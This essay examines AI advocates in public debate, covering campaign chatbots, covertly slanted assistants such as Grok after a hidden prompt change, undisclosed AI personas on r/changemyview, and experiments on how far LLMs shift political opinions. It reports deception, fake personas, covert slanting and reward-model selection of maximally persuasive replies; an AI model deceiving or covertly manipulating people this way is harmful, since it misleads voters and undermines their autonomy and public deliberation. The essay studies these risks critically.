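# Manipulation risks of AI advocates in public debate

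## What AI advocates are, and when persuasion becomes manipulation

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues for a position, openly or covertly, on someone's behalf. The systems now in use are large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and can write and hold conversations. A campaign, company, government or private person can instruct an LLM to defend a policy or recommend a candidate, and it can then hold thousands of conversations a day. Until recently, a campaign that wanted to talk with voters one by one needed staff and volunteers.

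LLMs have entered public debate in several ways. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use them for two-way text conversations, that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does, partly because they disagree about the evidence and partly because people use "persuasion" and "manipulation" to mean different things.

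An AI advocate acts on someone's behalf, whether that is a campaign, the company that built the assistant, or the user. An assistant that compares two tax plans at a user's request, with no instruction to favour either, is not an AI advocate, even if the user then changes sides.

### Four forms of AI advocate

Campaign chatbots are the most open form of AI advocate. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the US House of Representatives in West Virginia, is using one to text voters before the November 2026 election, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Campaigns usually supply the chatbot's material and keep it off the open web. Tom Carroll, founder of the vendor Convos.ai, told CBS News that the chatbot discusses only what the campaign loads in, such as its website, speeches and press releases. Another firm, Vector Political, trains its chatbots in deep canvassing, a technique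 that relies on long, empathetic listening, and uses a second bot to check the answers. Parsi's campaign receives every conversation, with a summary and a score for how far the voter agrees with him. He says his campaign tells voters at the start that they are texting with a chatbot, which most US states do not require. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes other vendors that train bots to sound like the candidate. Most people who receive such texts never reply.

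A general assistant can also be slanted without its users knowing. Whoever controls its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's first message, can direct it to favour one side. An assistant that argues for a position without disclosing that it is doing so is engaged in stealth persuasion. In May 2025 an employee of xAI, the company that makes the assistant Grok, changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes one such question, from a baseball podcast that wanted a player's statistics. xAI called the change unauthorised.

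That slant was easy to spot because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about, say, immigration would have been much harder for a single user to notice. An instruction from February 2025 came closer to this by directing Grok to censor criticism of Donald Trump and of Elon Musk, who owns xAI, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial politics was 'unauthorised'* (2025).

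Hidden biases in AI assistants matter more as voters come to rely on them. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who spends hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Rafael Batista, who studies AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how they choose sources, so outsiders can hardly tell what biases shape the answers.

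People outside the developer can also introduce a slant. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) reports that consultants now advise candidates to appear on the sites that chatbots draw on, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. One candidate for a transit board near Denver created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia, because chatbots did not seem to know that the race existed. He was publishing facts, but people with worse aims could use the same method.

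On the social network X, anyone who tags the AI assistant Grok in a thread gets a public reply, so users can bring it into an argument. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 such requests and their replies from March to May 2025. Users made 79.8% of the requests inside existing threads, and politics was the most common topic. Most requests were for information or a check on a claim. The researchers classed 12.5% as debate, meaning that users challenged a view or sought arguments to support one. Only some of these make Grok an advocate, since the category also includes questions such as whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer. When a user asks for arguments to use against an opponent and gets them, Grok is acting as that user's advocate in front of the thread's readers, who are usually few.

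Fake personas hide the most from an audience. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change their minds, announced that University of Zurich researchers had been posting AI-written comments there for months without telling members. The accounts passed as ordinary users, and one claimed to be a rape survivor and another a trauma counsellor. The researchers wanted to measure persuasion, but someone promoting a candidate could use the same method.

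### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Persuasion is changing someone's attitude or belief through communication. It includes both rational persuasion and manipulation, which is influence that misleads people or bypasses their judgement instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. This distinction follows *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind.

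Under their definitions, rationally persuasive and manipulative outputs are both likely to shape, reinforce or change what a person believes, prefers or does. Rationally persuasive outputs do so by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement) and mental shortcuts, or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the speaker instils a false belief. An advocate can also manipulate someone by exploiting their guilt or fear without making any false statements.

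These definitions judge persuasion by its method, not its result. El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's autonomy, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from what the person then believes or does. Honest argument can lead to outcome harm, as when someone uses good evidence to persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal to a child who turns out to be allergic to it. A manipulative message can lead someone to a choice that is good for them and still cause process harm. The distinction is useful in politics because voters disagree about which election results count as harm, but supporters of any party can object to an invented statistic.

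Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the words differently. Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as abandoning that process by deceiving them, so a chatbot's lies count as manipulation rather than persuasion. The distinction matters when reading experiments because attitude scales measure how much people's views changed, not why. A reported persuasive effect can therefore include the effects of both honest argument and manipulation.

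El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who urges a client to exercise by both citing proven health benefits and shaming the client's body. In politics, the harder case is an argument that is true but one-sided. For example, a voter might ask a chatbot that campaigns for rent caps what such caps do. The chatbot could give correct figures showing that rents fell for existing tenants in a city that adopted a cap, but leave out that developers there then built fewer flats.

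Every sentence in that answer is true and the facts are relevant, so it could count as rational persuasion. Yet El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among their mechanisms of persuasion because it draws attention away from facts that may matter more. They rate its risk as intermediate, below that of deception and tactics such as threats. They accept that any conversation has to arrange information somehow, but the arrangement becomes manipulative when, for example, it exploits biases to hide the most relevant information or distract from it.

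Much then depends on whether listeners know they are hearing only one side. A barrister also leaves out the opponent's best points, but few people would call that manipulation, since the court knows whom the barrister represents and hears the opponent as well. A text message that opens with the campaign's name comes fairly close to this, although no opponent speaks next. If the same answer comes from an assistant that the voter thinks is neutral, the voter has no reason to look for the flats that nobody built. Even with disclosure, a chatbot that knows only what its campaign has loaded may have no drawbacks to report. If the voter asks for drawbacks and the chatbot replies that there are none, it has gone from advocacy to misrepresentation.

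### Three routes of influence

Selective evidence means showing only the facts that favour one side, even if each is true. Framing means presenting the same facts in a way that favours one reading, as when a doctor quotes a treatment's survival rate instead of its mortality rate. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) includes both in a taxonomy of 38 techniques through which LLMs introduce political bias while appearing objective. The taxonomy records which side each technique favours when a model applies it unevenly. A single answer may look fair, and the slant appears only when it is compared with the answer to the equivalent question about the other party.

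Apparent authority is the credibility a speaker gains by seeming expert, neutral or personally experienced. LLMs can state false things with great confidence, which El-Sayed and colleagues class as fake expertise. According to *@GrokSet* (2026), X users often treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" of divisive questions, and its replies carry weight because people see them as objective. The invented rape survivor on r/changemyview drew authority from supposed personal experience.

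Perceived consensus is what a person believes most others think. An advocate can appeal to it by claiming that most people would disapprove of the listener's choice, a tactic El-Sayed and colleagues call social conformity pressure. An operator with many fake accounts can go further and create the appearance of a majority, known as a synthetic consensus. AI swarms, in which many AI-run personas work toward one goal, could make this cheaper.

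### How studies measure influence

In most experiments on AI advocates, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, are randomly assigned to a conversation with the advocate or to a control group, and then rate the statement again. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten UK policy positions and averaged the answers to three 0–100 questions for each. Their control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral, non-political topic.

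Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, in party loyalty and stubbornness as well as age, so any difference at the end comes from either the conversation or chance. The control conversation accounts for changes unrelated to the advocate's arguments, since people may answer differently simply because they are asked twice. Drop-outs can still distort the result. If people whom the advocate annoys leave early, those who remain will look more persuaded than the full group would have been. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of participants to drop-out, and found that AI's lead over human persuaders remained after they allowed for uneven losses.

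In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), all participants talk with an LLM that tries to change their views, and a randomly chosen group reads a warning first. Because everyone talks with the LLM, the experiment measures the effect of the warning, not the effect of the advocate.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that both groups start with an average agreement of 48 with a policy. After a chat about gardening the control group averages 50, and after a conversation with the advocate the treated group averages 58. The treated group has risen by 10 points, but 2 of those would probably have come anyway. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups at the end:

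58 − 50 = 8 percentage points (pp)

Some studies report effects in standard deviations instead. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 25 points here, the effect is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 standard deviations. On a question where people agree more closely, with a standard deviation of 16, the same 8 points would be 0.5 standard deviations. Standard deviations let readers compare studies that use different scales. Percentage points are easier to picture, as long as the reader remembers that they are points on the scale, not a percentage of people.

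The invented result implies that the advocate raised average agreement by about 8 points, within the limits of chance error. This doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides, since the same average could come from everyone moving 8 points or from 10% of people moving 80 points and the rest not moving. People switch sides only if they cross the middle of the scale, so someone who moves from 46 to 54 has switched, but someone who moves from 20 to 28 still opposes the policy. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues also count how many initial opponents ended up as supporters. A large British study found a shift of about 10 points, which Simon compares to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

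Changing someone's view of a policy may not change their vote, since they can still vote against the party that proposes it or not vote at all. Some studies come closer to measuring votes by asking about candidates. The study that CBS News describes, for example, used a 0–100 scale of support. But that still measures a stated preference among people who agreed to take part, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the persuasiveness of AI may differ for vote choice.

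The measured effect also changes over time, so some researchers question the same people again later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from their attitude studies again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among these people, the AI advocates' effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9. The 95% confidence interval for the later effect, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.4 to 3.3.

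## Four views of the danger

Researchers who accept the same experimental results still disagree about how dangerous AI advocates are. Some expect these systems to distort public debate and give influence to whoever controls them. Sceptics reply that few people will give an AI advocate their attention. Others think AI advocates could inform voters better and give small groups an advocate they could not otherwise afford. A fourth view is that covert advocacy wrongs people even if nobody changes their mind.

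The same writers often contribute to more than one of these arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments supply much of the evidence for alarm, also describe how AI advocates could help citizens. One of their co-authors, Tappin, calls the widespread concern about chatbots and mass political persuasion "rather overblown" in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*.

### AI advocates threaten public debate

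The case for alarm starts with AI's skill at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, in text conversations, AI systems changed people's views more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. A campaign that could once hire only a few good persuaders could now offer a better one to every voter willing to chat.

*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) offers a mathematical reason why skilled persuasion has been scarce until now. The paper treats persuasion by information as a search for a message that will move the listener, and proves that this search is NP-hard. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as they grow. A listener who receives a finished message has an easier task, much as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. If this is right, the effort of finding good arguments has limited how much persuasion people face,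 and a machine that finds them easily would lift that limit. However, the proof covers the hardest cases of an idealised problem, so only experiments can show whether LLMs are good at the search.

Another view concerns scale. Political campaigns have relied on door-knocking and advertising, which cost a lot and need people. Burtell and Woodside (2023) argued in *Artificial Influence* that AI systems with personal connections to their users could do this work more effectively, for less money and with almost no staff. New ideas normally spread as people persuade one another, which gives critics time to respond. Burtell and Woodside worried that a system talking to millions of people at once could shift opinion before political institutions were ready.

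Their example is a companion chatbot that its user treats as a friend or partner. After a political debate, it asks what the user thought, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one candidate. More recent writers stress how little such systems cost to run. Olejnik points out in *Weaponising AI for political persuasion* that a chatbot can persuade in any language and at any hour. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes a hypothetical local candidate in a tight race whose AI system engages voters on social media automatically.

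People who hold this view disagree about why such systems work. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* quotes a researcher, Teeny, who speaks of the "industrialization of influence" because AI could tailor a message to each person as an individual seller would. Olejnik thinks LLMs persuade by producing masses of factual-sounding claims, with no need to personalise them. The largest British study supports him on this point, since according to Simon, tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics did little. The argument from scale holds under both explanations, but the remedy differs, because denying campaigns personal data would weaken tailored messages but do little against a flood of plausible claims.

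Skill and scale would be less worrying if everyone had the same access to them. Burtell and Woodside expected persuasive power to shift towards people with AI expertise, money and personal data. They also saw that regulation could shift it towards states and criminals, who might keep using persuasive AI even if a law stopped companies from doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues are most concerned about actors who are already powerful. Large companies, campaigns and governments spend heavily on influencing opinion, and AI that outperforms experts would let them replace their professional persuaders as well as assist them. A well-funded side could then beat a rival that has the stronger case. This is the central harm in the argument, because people argue in public partly so that better reasons can win.

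Equal access would not remove the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the companies that build the systems gain leverage even when every campaign can use them, because those companies can decide which positions their models will argue for. For example, both sides in a referendum on rent caps might pay for the same model, which its supplier has trained to argue vigorously against rent caps but to answer requests for the opposite case with a balanced summary. The campaign against rent caps would then have a large advantage, even if it spent no more than its opponent and the supplier contacted no voters. This could happen without the supplier intending it, since a model can pick up a slant from the text it learns from.

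Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had chatbots from four companies argue either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay, or against a higher minimum wage. In their first experiment, the chatbots accepted the task in every conversation. A company could still supply weaker arguments for one side, which would be harder to detect than a refusal. Very few people may be needed to do this, as the employee who changed Grok's prompt showed. Chen and colleagues also worry that as people come to treat AI systems as authorities on politics, outsiders who gained control of those systems could exploit that trust in a mass campaign.

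The argument about suppliers is weakest when their systems are easy to replace. If a campaign can switch to another company's equally good model, or run one on its own computers, a supplier that refuses to argue its position loses a customer and changes little. Suppliers gain most if only a few companies make the best systems and those systems share the same bias. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that any prediction depends on assumptions about who gets access, whom they target and which safeguards are in place.

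### The threat is overstated

Sceptics look at the steps between writing a message and changing votes. In *Generative AI and elections*, Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, and the psychologist Sacha Altay examine the fear that AI will flood elections with misinformation. For that to change votes, they point out, AI would have to help people who spread falsehoods more than people who publish reliable information, and the false content would then have to reach voters, hold their attention and persuade them. They grant the first condition for the sake of argument, and say that the main obstacle is attention.

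People have limited time, and politics competes with entertainment for it. During an election, voters already receive more messages than they can take in, so one more has little effect, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Simon and Altay make an exception for subjects about which little information circulates. The transit board race near Denver, which chatbots seemed to have no information about, would be an example.

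Most people also rely on a few trusted sources for political news, according to Simon and Altay, and those who consume a lot of misinformation usually go looking for it. Producing more of it therefore changes little unless people want more than they can already find. The source also matters more than production quality. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more influence than a high-quality one from an ordinary account, because people trust the BBC to have checked it.

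It is even harder for an AI advocate to reach people, because it needs them to talk back. Tappin notes that most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so those willing to discuss it with a persuasive chatbot for five or ten minutes may be a fraction of those who would watch a short advert. In an invented example, one voter in a hundred on a campaign's list agrees to talk with its AI advocate, which raises their support by an average of 10 points, while half the list watches an advert that raises support by 1 point. Across the whole list, the advocate adds 0.1 points and the advert adds 0.5. The advocate would match the advert only if one voter in twenty agreed to talk.

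Opposing campaigns may also offset each other. If one side's advocate raises support for a policy and the other side's lowers it by as much, average opinion does not change, even though each conversation had a large effect. This holds only if both sides have similar systems and reach similar voters. It fails if the supplier has biased the model that both sides use, which is why the argument about suppliers is hard for sceptics to answer.

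Some of the sceptics' other points have lost force. Simon and Altay argued that AI makes personalised messages cheaper to write but no cheaper to deliver. Simon has since cited an estimate that LLM persuasion costs less per persuaded voter than traditional campaigning, even including the cost of reaching people. Simon and Altay also doubted that campaigns would use the technology well. Strategists often follow instinct over data, and after the 2024 US election the Democratic-aligned group Higher Ground Labs reported that most campaign teams had used AI only for small jobs such as drafting emails. But vendors now sell campaigns chatbots that hold whole conversations with voters.

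The sceptical case has changed with the evidence. Simon and Altay expected political messages to have small persuasive effects, whether or not they were tailored. By September 2026 Simon accepted that AI systems persuade well in experiments and called persuasiveness the "easy" part. He writes that getting someone's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He applies this to good causes as well as bad ones, so anyone who accepts his argument should also expect less from chatbots that try to talk people out of smoking.

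The attention argument applies to a campaign that has to find its audience, but not to a general assistant, whose users start the conversation themselves and often trust the answer. Simon and Altay replied that no AI company had said it would let parties send targeted messages through its system, and that users and the law would probably resist. Their reply covers parties that ask for permission, but not cases where the company itself or an intruder slants the assistant.

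Small shifts can also decide close elections, so a low average effect is less comforting. Simon and Altay do not claim that AI poses no risk, and they describe the evidence so far as thin. *Don't Panic Yet*, the paper from which they adapted their essay, argues that social and political conditions limit AI's effects. They see the main dangers to democracy in those conditions, such as elites who attack elections and democratic freedoms, and declining trust in institutions.

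### AI advocacy can improve debate

Tappin argues that mass persuasion is not harmful in itself, since candidates win votes by persuading people and movements for social progress have relied on persuasion too. If a chatbot led voters to switch parties by giving them accurate evidence and reasonable arguments, it would be hard to say what harm it had done.

AI advocates also seem to persuade largely by supplying information. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI advocates' advantage to how much information they deliver quickly, and suggest that citizens could end up better informed. Simon mentions that governments or platforms could use such systems to move people away from harmful conspiracy theories. A believer may have met plenty of people who scoff at the theory but few with the time to answer each of its details, as an AI advocate can.

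Cheap systems could also spread skilled advocacy more widely. A tenants' group cannot pay for professional canvassers, but it might afford a chatbot that argues at least as well. Hackenburg and colleagues think this could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. Simon and Altay think AI could also bring reliable information, in the right language, to linguistic minorities, first-time voters and rural voters, whom mainstream media often neglect. They compare tailored messages to the old party practice of building coalitions by speaking to each interest group about its own concerns. They think what matters is whether citizens still come across a variety of views.

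How much small groups gain depends on how large ones use the same tools. A cheap AI advocate could make a small charity as persuasive as its rival in any single conversation, but the rival can still pay to reach more people. If reach decides these contests, as the sceptics believe, the richer side stays ahead.

#### What AI advocates should be compared with

Tappin argues that an AI advocate should be compared with whatever people would have encountered otherwise, rather than with an honest and balanced speaker, beside whom it will usually look bad. Medical researchers likewise test a new drug against the existing treatment, because a drug that beats a placebo may still be no better than what patients would have received. Political adverts are typically full of spin and cherry-picking, he writes, so an AI advocate that uses selective evidence might still be better than the advert it replaces.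 He does not offer this as an excuse, and says that people should want chatbots to do better than the average advert.

How well chatbots seem to inform people can depend on what they are compared with. In studies Tappin describes, people who used chatbots to look up facts ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who received no information. Their beliefs were about as accurate as those of people who searched the internet. The chatbots did as well as material written by experts in some studies and worse in others. These chatbots were answering questions, not arguing for a side, so the studies do not show that AI advocates inform people.

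Nobody yet knows what AI advocates replace. If a voter chats with a campaign's bot instead of watching an attack advert, public debate may improve. But if the chat replaces a talk with a well-informed neighbour, or comes on top of adverts the voter still sees, the poor quality of adverts is no defence of the bot. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a technology for a while. The comparison will also shift as chatbots spread, because the friends people would otherwise have talked to may be busy with chatbots too.

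A comparison of accuracy would miss one advantage of adverts, which is that journalists and opponents can see and answer them. Only the voter and the campaign may see a private chat, so a false claim in it may go uncorrected.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI advocates could leave citizens better informed only if two conditions hold. The advocates must be accurate, and in their experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. Listeners must also absorb what they hear, and a rapid stream of claims could leave them unable to tell which ones matter.

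### Covert advocacy wrongs people even when it fails

A campaign could deceive a million people without changing a single vote. Many people would still say it had wronged its audience, because they would judge it by how it treated those people rather than by its results. People are entitled to make up their own minds, and to do that they need to know who is speaking and on whose behalf. An advocate that hides this withholds information its listeners would have used in deciding what to believe, so they have a complaint whatever they end up believing.

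Immanuel Kant gave a classic version of this argument in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Someone who borrows money on a false promise to repay uses the lender for a purpose the lender could not agree to, since the plan works only while the lender does not know about it. Stealth persuasion works the same way. Secrecy helps an assistant's owner only because some users would allow for the slant or go elsewhere if they knew the owner had told the assistant to favour one party.

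*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes how manipulation looks to its target, who feels "played" and, looking back on the decision, cannot understand their own motives. A voter who never notices a change has no such feeling, so a survey of satisfied users would not detect the manipulation.

The idea of process harm covers part of this, but the argument from wrongs also applies to attempts at manipulation that fail. Philosophical work on propaganda can likewise treat manipulation as bad even where it works less well than people fear. Members of r/changemyview came there to argue with one another, and on this view the Zurich researchers wronged them by posting as an invented rape survivor, even if no reader changed their mind.

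#### The independence of voices

Deception can damage a whole debate as well as the people in it. In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst argue that democratic deliberation depends on independent voices. A crowd can be wise only if its members are distinct individuals, and that independence collapses when one operator speaks through thousands of fake personas.

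A result from the French mathematician Condorcet shows why independent judgement matters. Suppose that each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that each judges separately. Their majority will be right about 98% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Now suppose that one operator runs all 101 accounts. The majority is then one judgement repeated 101 times, so it is right 60% of the time at best, and less often if the operator picked the answer for its own advantage. Running 51 of the accounts would be enough to decide the majority. People who use an online discussion to learn what others think are making a similar count, although the discussion is not a vote.

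This loss does not depend on anyone adopting the operator's opinion. Once readers know that many accounts may be fake, they have reason to discount the real ones too, and a genuine campaign with wide support becomes harder to recognise. Marcus and colleagues also fear a direct effect on opinion, since people look to their peers to see what is normal and swarms could make fringe views look popular. That fear belongs to the case for alarm and needs much more evidence about how people react than the point about independence does.

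#### Objections to the argument from wrongs

Fake crowds existed before LLMs. Burtell and Woodside mention people whom the Chinese government is thought to recruit to post in its favour, so that it seems more popular. Automation makes this cheaper, but it is still the same kind of act. Someone who condemns AI personas on these grounds should therefore condemn paid commenters too, and most defenders of the argument would presumably agree.

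Voters also accept some pretences in ordinary politics. They know that candidates rarely write their own speeches, and few feel deceived. A chatbot that writes in a candidate's voice is more open to objection than a speechwriter, because a candidate reads a speech before delivering it and takes responsibility for every line, whereas nobody in the campaign may have read the chatbot's reply before it reaches the voter. This objection mostly disappears if the campaign says at the start that the voter is talking to a chatbot. Disclosure also makes one-sided advocacy harder to condemn, as with a barrister, who is known to be arguing for one side. The argument from wrongs is therefore strongest against assistants that people believe to be neutral.

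The views conflict most sharply when deception does good. Suppose a fake persona uses only accurate evidence to talk someone out of a dangerous belief about vaccines. This improves debate if we judge by results, but wrongs the person if we judge by how the advocate treated them. The conflict would matter less in practice if advocates could persuade equally well without deception. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If that holds for conversations too, people with good aims have little reason to deceive anyone.

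### Where the views part

The alarmed and hopeful views both depend on AI advocates having substantial, lasting effects, because an advocate that barely persuades anyone can neither capture a debate nor correct many false beliefs. Weak or short-lived effects would support the sceptics but would not weaken the objection to deception.

A large persuasive effect could be good if the AI advocate relies mainly on accurate and relevant facts. It is a reason for concern if false claims work just as well as true ones, or if the advocate misleads people by selecting which true facts to present.

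People have a reason to be cautious when a chatbot openly speaks for a campaign, but they lose that reason when the speaker seems to be a trusted assistant or a persona with an invented past. This difference matters directly to the moral argument. It also matters to the sceptics' claim that people rely on sources they trust, since a slanted assistant may be one of those sources.

A single advocate supplies arguments, but a group of fake personas can also change readers' beliefs about how many other people agree. Whether readers then change their own opinions is a separate question, and it matters more to the case for alarm than to the moral case.

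On whether AI advocates reach people at all, the sceptics have their best evidence if voters ignore campaign chatbots, and their biggest problem if people take political questions to an assistant unprompted.

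## How far AI advocates move opinions in experiments

Until recently, there was little evidence that AI advocates have large effects. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) pooled earlier experiments and found that AI systems did no better than human communicators on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) did not find that a conversation with an LLM changed people's views more than a single written message. Chen and colleagues first compared a chatbot with human campaign messages using the older model Claude 3.5, and detected no difference between their effects.

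In newer experiments, which are larger and use better models, AI advocates have moved average opinion by about 10 points on a 100-point scale and have outperformed skilled human persuaders. Most of the movement disappeared within months.

### What makes an AI advocate more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Each participant talked with one of 19 LLMs that argued for a political position. The positions covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Participants had to stay for only two exchanges to get paid, but conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine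 minutes.

Some participants read a 200-word message from an LLM instead of talking with it. A message from OpenAI's GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 6.1 percentage points, and the effect of a conversation with the same model was 2.9 points larger. For OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points, and the effect of a conversation was 3.6 points larger. A gap of about three points is easy to miss in a small study, which may be why earlier researchers did not find it.

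#### Size and training

The researchers also tested whether larger models persuade better, since that would favour whoever can afford them. They measured size by the computation used in a model's initial training. Across all the models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. The smallest model tested moved opinions by 1.2 points, while Llama3.1-405B, a very large model that anyone can download, moved them by 8.7.

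Size mattered less among the most advanced commercial models, because each company shapes its models through its own post-training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, more than either GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok-3, although both were probably much larger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which differed mainly in its post-training. That gap is larger than the 3.2-point gain that the study's trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

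The researchers then tried post-training models specifically to persuade. Training open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. They got a larger gain with a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the listener. At every turn, the advocate drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3.

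According to Hackenburg and colleagues, using a reward model to choose among drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models, perhaps because their drafts are so similar that choosing among them makes little difference.

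This result weakens the argument that power will go to the few companies with the largest models. A group with a modest budget could build a strong advocate on an open model and avoid any safeguards a commercial supplier imposes. It would still need training data, and it is hard to get records of tens of thousands of conversations that show how far each listener's opinion moved. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that supported a later study by the same team, does not let researchers share such transcripts, partly because others could train persuasive models on them.

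#### Personalization

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether an AI advocate is more persuasive when it has information about the person it is talking to. In one version, they gave the model the participant's starting score and written reasons for it. In another, they trained the model on conversations that also included nine facts about each person, such as age, party and trust in AI, and gave the same information to the reward model.

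On average, personalization added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no version added more than 1 point. Personalization can help a lot only if people respond very differently to the same argument, and these results suggest they mostly do not. The gain may still matter to a campaign that talks with millions of people, but such a campaign would gain far more from choosing a better model.

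The AI advocate in these experiments knew only a few facts about a stranger and what that person had written minutes earlier. The experiments did not test a companion chatbot of the kind that worried Burtell and Woodside. Such a chatbot would have months of private conversation to draw on, and its user might trust it as a friend.

#### Instructions

The choice of instruction mattered more than personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight instructions, most of them drawn from research on persuasion. The simplest, which was to be as persuasive as possible, had an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to supply facts and evidence had the largest effect, at 10.6 points. Moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction, as did deep canvassing, which some vendors of campaign chatbots favour. The researchers stress that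 these techniques may still work well when people use them, since listeners may not feel that an AI system understands them.

To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, given the LLM, instruction, training and personal data involved. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in a typical one. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, it was 26.1. The 500 conversations also contained more false claims than usual.

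### Adverts and elections

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign adverts, because an effect of 10 points is hard to judge without knowing what ordinary campaigning achieves. Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Some of those assigned to the immigration issue watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state college fees. Others discussed the issue with a chatbot that argued the same side, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

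The researchers counted how many people supported the policy afterwards, so the effects are in percentages of people, not points on a scale. On immigration, the advert raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. Because of a technical fault, people who should have seen an advert against a higher minimum wage saw a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect from their earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The advert's estimated effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is stronger evidence because the same experiment tested both formats.

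The chatbots also held people's attention for longer. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words over seven exchanges, which take much longer to read than an advert takes to watch. A campaign can use the comparison to judge how each format affects someone who sits through it, but not which is the better use of money.

In a second experiment with 6,157 people in November 2025, newer chatbots argued against each participant's existing view. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and xAI's Grok 4 at 11.8. Claude also had the largest effect and Grok the smallest on each issue. A campaign's choice of chatbot could therefore change its effect by several points.

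The chatbots were much more persuasive when they argued for the two policies than against them. Claude's effect was 26.2 points when it argued for them and 11.8 when it argued against. Chen and colleagues cannot say why, because the people who heard each side had started with opposite views, and one group may have been easier to persuade. If the models caused the difference, rival campaigns using the same chatbot would not cancel each other out as the sceptics expect.

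#### When more facts did not help

Chen and colleagues also reused word for word the instruction to supply facts and evidence. Averaged across the models, it did no better than a plain instruction to persuade. In the November experiment, it raised Claude's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 and Grok's from 10.4 to 13.7, but these gains are small relative to the margins of error. Gemini's effect fell slightly, and GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the instruction in August.

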